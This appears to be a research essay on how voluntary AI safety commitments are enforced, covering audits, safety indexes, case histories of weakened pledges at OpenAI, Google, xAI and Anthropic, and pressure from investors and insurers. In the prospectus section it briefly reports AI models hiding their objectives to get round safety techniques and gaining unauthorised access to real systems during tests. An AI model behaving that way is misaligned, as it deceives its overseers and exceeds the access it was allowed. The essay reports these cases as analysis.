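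Outsiders can easily miss a precursor such as a skipped test, whereas anyone who walks in can see a sleeping operator. An inspector with access to logs, test records and colleagues could detect a skipped test almost as easily. But visibility alone may not be enough. The chemical industry's emissions data were public throughout, and members of its self-regulation program still did not outperform non-members.

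Some AI projects resemble Ostrom's commons more closely than the frontier developers do. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies data cooperatives, public computing programmes, open model collaborations and similar schemes by what they share and which of Ostrom's eight principles they apply. The taxonomy includes graduated sanctions, but the tools the paper singles out for holding model developers to account, such as standard documentation for each model and an index of company transparency, are forms of monitoring and carry no penalty of their own.

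Garrido-Merchán also argues that technical design can enforce rules, for example by controlling who can access a model and how. A shared project such as a public computing programme could therefore easily graduate its sanctions by cutting a rule-breaker's allocation, then suspending it, then excluding the user. Frontier developers mostly buy or build their own computing power and own their models, so their peers have much less to withhold from them.

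## Audits and case histories of missed or weakened commitments

Frontier developers can withhold little from one another, but anyone can criticise them in public. Reputational damage is the easiest of the four sanctions to impose because it requires no law or membership rules, and critics have used it since developers made their first safety commitments in 2023.

Accountability requires more than criticism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition with three conditions: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Public audits help with the first, but a developer can usually choose whether to answer its critics, and it faces consequences only if others treat it differently afterwards.

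### What the audits measured

Two years after the first White House promises, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well companies had kept them. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its AI systems, and searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered the 30 questions for each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

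The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the top six scores, but they are also among the biggest developers and have more resources to write reports, so membership may have had little effect on their scores.

Companies did best, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images, although half of them got full marks simply because they made no models that produce either. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven scored zero and nobody got full marks on the three questions.)

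A score of zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose this for security reasons. The method could also score companies too highly, because Wang and colleagues used only what each company had published and ignored leaks and press reports. OpenAI therefore came first despite reports that it had given a safety team too little computing power, though it did lose the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

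Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, found safety frameworks vague, even though developers write them to say what they will do, which should make them easier to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

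These marks partly reflect a demanding standard, but a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 51%, nearly triple the typical developer's score. The third-place result for G42, an Emirati company, needs some caution because SaferAI had helped to write the company's framework.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, which makes a breach hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to internal planning than to holding companies to account. They gave each company credit for what it had written, whether or not it had done it.

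The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a questionnaire that five of the companies completed. The experts could not verify what the companies told them. In its two-page summary, the institute says it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". According to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had said that the purpose of the first edition was not to shame anybody.

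The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral auditor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the institute's graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. That complaint may be fair for some questions, but it hardly explains why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

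### Whether low scorers improved

The institute has graded many of the same companies repeatedly, so its index is the best record of change over time. The table gives overall scores from three editions, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
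| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Of the four companies that scored lowest in July 2025, three had improved a year later, while xAI's score had fallen by nearly half. Most of the changes are too small to mean much. The panel's membership changed between editions, and in 2026 the institute added questions on safety incidents and military work that probably lowered some grades. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell most of the way back, which suggests the scores are quite noisy.

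A more telling test is whether companies followed specific advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) gave each company advice on raising its score with fairly modest effort. The next table compares some of that advice with what the panel and SaferAI found later.

| Advice in July 2025 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic should publish its whistleblowing policy | Done |
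| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should do the same | None had published a full policy |
| Zhipu should publish the framework it promised at Seoul | Not done |
| DeepSeek should publish a framework | Not done |
| xAI should strengthen its draft framework | Final version published, but weaker in several places |
| Every company should publish a concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leaders |

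Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes almost no effort, yet only one of four companies did it. OpenAI had already published its policy, but only after journalists revealed that it contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. A scandal over one document seems to have done more to prompt publication than a poor grade did.

Tegmark told Axios that the questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed to the growing number of companies that answer it. Meta began answering in 2026, but xAI stopped in the same edition. A developer that expects a bad grade can decline to cooperate with the graders, much as a company facing harsh penalties can leave a voluntary scheme.

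A company's overall score can also rise while part of its safety testing declines. In July 2025 the panel praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on whether its models helped with dangerous biology. A year later, no company had run such trials on the flagship model under review, but Anthropic's overall score had risen by 0.02 points.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and the pledge was worth a great deal of money.

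The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the actual share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The size of this breach is hard to determine. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz quotes, said that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. The pledge also referred to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, and the company has grown enormously since. If its total had tripled, 5% of the original amount would be less than 2% of the new total. The four years also do not end until July 2027. On the loosest reading of the pledge, even the New Yorker's figure might not prove a breach, though hardly anyone who heard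 the announcement in 2023 would have understood it that way.

The most prominent objector was Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, who resigned in May 2024. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team. When US senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge, it replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, but did not say how much computing power that work had received.

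The clearest consequence was the loss of staff. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left by August 2024. They had other grievances too, so the broken pledge cannot account for all the departures. A year later, the institute's panel still advised OpenAI to rebuild its safety team, but ranked the company second in the industry.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

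Google had promised at the White House to publish a report on each major new model, and at Seoul to be open about how it applied its safety framework. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without any safety documentation. About three weeks later it published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and tests), and at the end of April it published fuller results.

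Google said that the March version was experimental and that documentation would come when the model became generally available. By that standard the documentation was early, since general release came in June. But the public could already use the model in March, and calling it experimental would not have reduced any danger it posed.

Journalists and AI policy researchers complained in April. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, even if the company labelled it "experimental". Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, checked its models.

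Google received some bad publicity over the episode but suffered no obvious lasting harm. Its score in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was higher than in July, partly because it had completed the questionnaire and shared details of its whistleblowing policy. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which it released that November, and a separate report on the tests its framework requires.

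Google also loosened the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues compared the September 2025 version with its predecessor. Google had named three internal councils that oversaw decisions, but now referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It had said that it would update its safety case for a model, but now said only that it might. A new clause let it consider how much risk a model added beyond that of models competitors had already released. These changes matter more than the late model card, but they attracted far less attention because finding them requires a line-by-line comparison, while a missing document is easy to notice and report.

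### xAI's missed deadline and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft in time, but said the draft applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed that deadline. xAI gave no public reason for the delay.

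In July, xAI released Grok 4, one of the strongest models then available, without a model card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both work for competitors, but anyone could check that the model card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results.

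xAI published both the final framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, so critics eventually got the two documents they had asked for. The framework, however, was weaker than the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on tests of hacking skill exceeded the ones it removed. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify the police immediately of certain threats into a statement that it may do so.

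Removing a limit just after a model passes it is about the most suspicious revision a developer can make. xAI may have had a sound reason for doing so, such as finding that the tests were poor measures of real danger. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI had learned something or was evading its commitment.

The consequences for xAI built up slowly. SaferAI's score for the company fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% that December. The company kept fourth place in the institute's index in December, then dropped to seventh with an F in July 2026. The panel's reasons for the F included large gaps in xAI's risk assessment and reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children, so the missed deadline can explain only a small part of the grade. The company, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East now calls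 SpaceXAI, responded by offering the auditors less information.

### Anthropic's revised policy

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause even if its rivals did not. This broke no rule in force at the time. Stelling and colleagues contrast this open weakening with the changes at Google and xAI, because Anthropic explained at length why it thought pausing alone would only help less careful rivals.

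One reviewer on the institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel's first recommendation to the company was to reverse it. Anthropic cannot have started the trend, because in April 2025 OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on what rivals did, and Google had added its clause about competitors that September. The panel also criticised OpenAI, Google and Meta for backing away from promises to pause. But Anthropic's change was probably more damaging in one respect, because it gives rivals an easy excuse not to pause if even the company with the strongest reputation for caution thinks it cannot do so alone.

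Anthropic's overall score in the index barely changed after it dropped the pledge, going from 2.67 to 2.66, and the company stayed in first place. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers liked the detail of the new policy and its provision for outside reviews, and each could decide how much weight to give the lost pledge. The panel had also changed slightly, so the rise may mean little, but there is no sign of a penalty.

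As of the July 2026 index, Anthropic had not restored the pledge. It had joined OpenAI in endorsing the idea of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once under terms that everyone could verify.

| | OpenAI, 2023–24 | Google, 2025 | xAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 20% of computing power for alignment research | Reports on major new models | A final framework by May, and published test results | To pause alone if safeguards fell short |
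| What happened | Team reportedly got far less | Model card about three weeks late | Framework three months late, model card six weeks late | Company dropped the pledge |
| Company's explanation | Pledge covered all safety work | Release was experimental | None for the deadline; an adviser said it had tested Grok 4 | Pausing alone would help careless rivals |
| Visible cost | Loss of senior safety staff | Bad press, a letter from 60 lawmakers | Criticism from rivals' researchers, later a failing grade | Criticism, but no fall in rank |
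| Next step | Disbanded the team | Published the results, then loosened its framework | Published both documents, with weaker commitments | Kept the change |

### Resignations and the call to leave

Employees can penalize a company in ways that outsiders cannot. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and people take their opinion of a company seriously because they have seen how it works. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the subject surged, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged that current models posed little danger.

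David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". Auditors depend on these reports more than on any other documents. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged staff who cared about safety to quit frontier AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

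If many employees resigned at once, developers would lose expertise they could not replace quickly, so they might offer real concessions to prevent it. A threat to leave would be stronger if staff named a condition, such as restoring a particular commitment, because the company would then know how to keep them. Companies can much more easily withstand resignations that come one at a time and cite the company's whole culture.

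In 2024, about half of the relevant researchers left OpenAI within months, but the company neither revived the team nor showed that it had kept the 20% pledge. The people who leave are also those most likely to have objected from inside. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the engineers who reported sleeping operators could do so because they were still in the control room. Mass departures might therefore make breaches more likely and harder to detect.

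Staying at a company is useful only if employees can speak up safely. By July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and the institute's reviewers found both weak on how the company would investigate a complaint. Meta was still enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company. Better protection for people who report breaches would probably help enforcement more than more resignations would, though some staff could reasonably decide they no longer want to help build the technology at all.

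### What criticism changed

Critics had the most success when they asked for a document. Google produced its test results, xAI its framework and model card, and OpenAI its whistleblowing policy. In each case critics could name what was missing, and the company could supply it without slowing its work. Criticism has not yet led a company to restore a dropped promise to pause, or led OpenAI to provide the computing power that its Superalignment team expected.

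The likely reason is the size of the penalty. If bad publicity cost a developer, say, $5 million in lost goodwill and harder recruitment, that would outweigh the $100,000 saved by skipping a report, but not the $200 million that an early release might bring. Bad publicity is therefore a plausible first step for late or missing paperwork, but too weak to be the only penalty for releasing a dangerous model.

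Rankings weaken the sanction further when companies lower their standards together. Four leading developers retreated from their pledges to pause, but the top three stayed in the same order. Customers and job applicants who compare companies will still prefer the one at the top, even if its standards have fallen. The frameworks have the same flaw, since several companies now judge a model's risk partly by what their rivals have released.

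Sanctions also risk punishing candour. Anthropic explained its revision and drew heavy criticism, while Google and xAI made changes without giving clear reasons and drew much less. If that pattern continued, a developer would do better to weaken its commitments quietly. Auditors could counter this by comparing each new framework with the last one and deducting more marks for unannounced weakening. SaferAI already publishes some comparisons of this kind.

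Even in the successful cases, criticism may have had less effect than it appears. Google published its results on Gemini 2.5 Pro four months before the British lawmakers wrote, so their letter cannot have prompted the publication. The complaints in April might have prompted it, but Google had said it intended to publish anyway. xAI released its framework in the same month that European rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The institute links many of the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Anthropic may have published its whistleblowing policy for similar reasons.

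Case histories can also understate how well fear of embarrassment works, because they record only the failures and not the breaches it may have prevented. Rost's comparison of six ways of governing AI, including voluntary commitments, has a similar limit, because so few cases can reveal a pattern but cannot establish its cause.

A better test is possible because the institute began grading Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. Graders who did not know the dates could score both companies' documents from before and after they joined the index, alongside documents from similar developers that the index has never covered. If the graded companies improved faster, especially on the points where the panel had advised them, that would be fairly good evidence that reputational pressure works.

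## Exclusion from industry bodies and pressure from investors

Critics can embarrass a developer but rarely control anything it needs. Other developers know about attacks and weaknesses it may not have discovered, suppliers provide its computing power, and investors provide its money. Any of these groups could in principle penalize a breach by withholding what the developer needs from them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

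The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers launched in July 2023. Its *Our mission* page lists three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. These tasks do not include checking whether members keep their promises.

In June 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, to join, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publish guidelines for assessing and reducing their risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, support outside research and testing, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

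A company that abolished its safety reviews would no longer meet these conditions, which would give the other members grounds to question it and eventually suspend it. But the conditions mostly require a member to have procedures, which a company can still skip when a release is urgent. Google probably would not have broken any of the conditions by publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late.

The Forum's membership page does not mention a power to suspend or expel members. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no bylaws and no case of the Forum disciplining a member for a safety breach. The Forum may have unpublished rules, and it would probably deliver a first warning in private, as the nuclear industry's institute did. But if other developers don't hear about a sanction, it can deter only the company that receives it.

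A member expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would mainly lose access to the information that other members share. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards).

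Excluding a careless developer from the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings about flaws would make its models easier to misuse, and other people would suffer much of the resulting harm. The remaining members would also no longer hear about the flaws that developer found. The Forum would do better to keep sending it warnings and take away privileges, such as a say in drafting standards or the right to advertise membership. These penalties are mild, and a company that expected to gain $200 million from an early release would hardly notice them.

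Expulsion also has no effect on developers that never joined. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, the three lowest scorers in the latest AI Safety Index, were not on the Forum's 2025 list of members. The Forum has only six members, so expelling one would remove a sixth of its membership and one of its funders. The American chemical industry's association had far more members, yet it had never expelled one when King and Lenox studied it.

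### What competition law allows

Rivals that jointly refuse to deal with a company risk breaking competition law, even if their aim is safety. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its burner a seal of approval after arbitrary tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The US Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. In 1978 the court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap work would be dangerous.

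The law is less strict about expelling a member from an industry body. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. For that treatment, the expelled company generally had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Expelling a developer from the Forum would probably be lawful, largely because the developer could compete without the Forum's warnings and would suffer little damage.

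Refusing to rent computing power to a developer that had breached its commitments would be a more effective penalty, but a legally riskier one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members of the Forum and three of the largest cloud computing providers. If they agreed to refuse, they could halt much of the developer's work, but they would also be combining against a competitor. Written rules, a neutral decision-maker and a right of reply would make the agreement easier to defend, and so would a gradual procedure showing that the members had tried something less drastic first, but only legislation could make the companies reasonably sure of winning a legal challenge.

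### What suppliers and customers could withhold

A supplier has much more freedom to drop a customer when it acts alone. In January 2021, after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler. Amazon said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had no effective way to remove such material. Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The site was offline for about a month before it found another host.

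This was a graduated sanction of a sort, since warnings came before withdrawal, but Parler was a small customer. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments. A supplier owed a large share of that sum would be very reluctant to cut the company off over a skipped test.

Customers can apply pressure more gradually, because many can reduce their use of a model quickly without ending their contracts. They could also demand evidence that a developer had followed its safety framework. However, a business that buys AI gets most of the benefit of a better model and bears only a small part of any catastrophic risk, so it is likely to care more about quality and price than about safety.

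### Terms of funding and seats on the board

Investors have the most influence before they hand over their money. They could pay in instalments that depend on safety audits, or lend at an interest rate that rises after each breach. Banks already offer "sustainability-linked" loans, whose interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets targets such as lower emissions. On a $10 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point costs $25 million a year, which is enough to discourage a company from skipping paperwork. To match a $200 million gain from an early release, the rate would have to rise by two percentage points.

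Lenders and suppliers already impose severe penalties for financial breaches. Mills reports that if Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could be in default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to computing power. Investors could impose similar consequences for breaches of safety commitments. The first penalty should be less severe, because a developer close to default has a strong reason to risk a rushed release.

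A rich developer can also refuse investors' conditions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. It will eventually need much more to meet its computing commitments, so investors may regain bargaining power.

A board seat gives an investor early knowledge of problems, but not necessarily control. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's board had seven seats before it went public, and investors with voting preferred shares elected one of them. An earlier version of the charter required either that director or 61% of the board to consent to certain decisions, but the company later removed this provision.

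Investors can act fast when they think their money is in danger. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The episode suggests that a board trying to discipline a successful executive may face opposition from investors. It did not test whether investors would punish a breach of a safety commitment, because the board had not accused Altman of one.

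### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions, which are usually advisory even if they pass. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on misinformation produced by AI. Similar proposals won about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2024. A proposal for a board committee on AI won about 10% at Amazon that year.

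Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 51% at Alphabet. The founders can therefore defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. The 17% at Meta looks more impressive given that it was over two-fifths of the votes Zuckerberg did not control.

Founders' control only partly explains these votes. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, and most of their ordinary investors also voted no. The four proposals asked only for reports or better oversight. A proposal to delay a profitable model until it had passed its tests would probably have won even less support.

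### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the public its first chance to own shares in a company devoted entirely to frontier AI. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
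| N | Strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Other employees | Votes on a few matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of Anthropic's two share classes is for sale. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the founders' 50.1% of the votes applies to shareholder proposals. If public investors wanted Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause development unilaterally, they could gather at most 49.9% of the votes without the founders. The business partners, which might have the most influence in negotiations, have almost no votes.

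The trust is a more promising source of discipline because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can remove most of the directors, a far stronger sanction than a critical resolution. Mowshowitz is sceptical because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and its trustees seem better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

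Shareholders have one other legal route because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over that balance if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many funds could sue. They would struggle to win, though, because courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

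Anthropic's governance structure protects it both from investors who want it to take more risks and from investors who want to punish it for taking too many. Whether that makes the public safer depends mostly on the founders and trustees.

### What the prospectus disclosed

Publicly traded companies must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue a company that omits or misstates something important. This gives a listed developer a reason to be honest about its safety record that a voluntary commitment does not provide.

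Anthropic's list of risks is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when that company went public. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also acknowledged it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Mills reports its disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

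The legal claims included a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic largely won in a district court in August and lost before an appeals panel in September. It told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ended. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned more broadly that its position on safety could provoke hostile regulation. Investors who read this learned that keeping a commitment can also cost them money, and some might therefore want fewer commitments.

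Long lists of risks also protect the company that writes them, since it is hard to sue a company over a danger it described in detail. But a company can still be sued if it presents a danger as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, and Alphabet's next reports to investors did not mention it. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

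That case is a useful precedent for AI near misses because the penalty was for concealing the flaw, not for having it. A developer that told investors it might one day fail to follow its safety framework, when it knew that it already had, could face a similar claim. But damages in such cases depend on what shareholders lost, so they would recover little over a skipped test that endangered millions of people but did not affect the share price.

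Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Prospectuses grew out of the railway manias, and Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. It could fill the gap if people outside the company could sue over false statements in it.

### Insurers

An insurer could apply graduated sanctions to a careless developer by raising its premiums each year and eventually refusing to renew its cover. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares insuring AI developers with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every improvement. An insurer that covered several AI developers and many of their potential victims would have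 a similar interest in preventing accidents.

So far, insurers have mostly withdrawn from covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Under a blanket exclusion, a company gets no insurance benefit from being careful. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

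Even ordinary claims, when large, have strained the insurance market. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and Semafor reported that the company would pay some of this from its own funds. Semafor also reported that insurers lost heavily on cyberattacks in the 2010s before they learned to price them, largely by raising premiums and narrowing cover. Insurers may learn to price AI risks too, but only from accidents small enough for them to survive financially.

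### Testing for a market penalty

A fall in the share price is potentially the largest sanction. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth more than $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, so a 1% fall would erase at least $13 billion in market value. The company would not lose that cash, but its founders' and employees' shares would be worth less, and it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

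The price moved much further than that in the first few weeks. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

| Time | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | – |
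| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | +11% |

None of these moves has an obvious connection to a broken safety promise. On 24 November, Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was not immediately clear. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that buyers and sellers were still working out what the company was worth. Anthropic had disclosed its models' unauthorised access a month earlier, so the offer price should already have reflected it.

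Economists would look for a penalty with an event study, which compares a share's return just after some news with the return it would probably have had otherwise:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. If α is zero and β is 1.5, the share should fall by about 3.5% on a day when the market falls by 2.3%, as the Nasdaq index did on 19 November. If the share falls by 5% instead, the extra 1.5 percentage points are the abnormal return.

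Researchers usually need several months of earlier trading to estimate α and β, but Anthropic had completed only eleven sessions by 4 December. They also need to know exactly when investors learned of the breach, and to be sure that the news surprised them and that no other important news arrived at the same time. Few breaches meet these conditions, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were all private companies at the time of the lapses and weakened commitments described in the previous section.

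Google was publicly traded when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, but its share price can hardly be used to measure investors' reaction either. The missing report became news gradually, and in early April new American tariffs caused the S&P 500 to fall by more than 10% in two days.

Studying a single breach can also miss a very large penalty. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, a fall has to reach about 3% before statisticians can confidently distinguish it from chance. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, that is about $39 billion. Averaging across 25 similar breaches would reduce the threshold to about 0.6%, but nobody has a list of 25 well-dated breaches by publicly traded frontier developers. The lack of evidence for a market penalty is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

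The broad fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is not evidence that investors punish breaches of safety commitments. Tangermann attributes investors' nervousness to the industry's debts, its spending on data centres, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and the election of lawmakers who oppose data centres. Others doubted that the returns would justify the cost. A fall for these reasons affects careful and careless developers alike. To show that investors were punishing breaches, researchers would have to find that companies with worse safety records lost more than otherwise similar ones.

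### Speed and discipline

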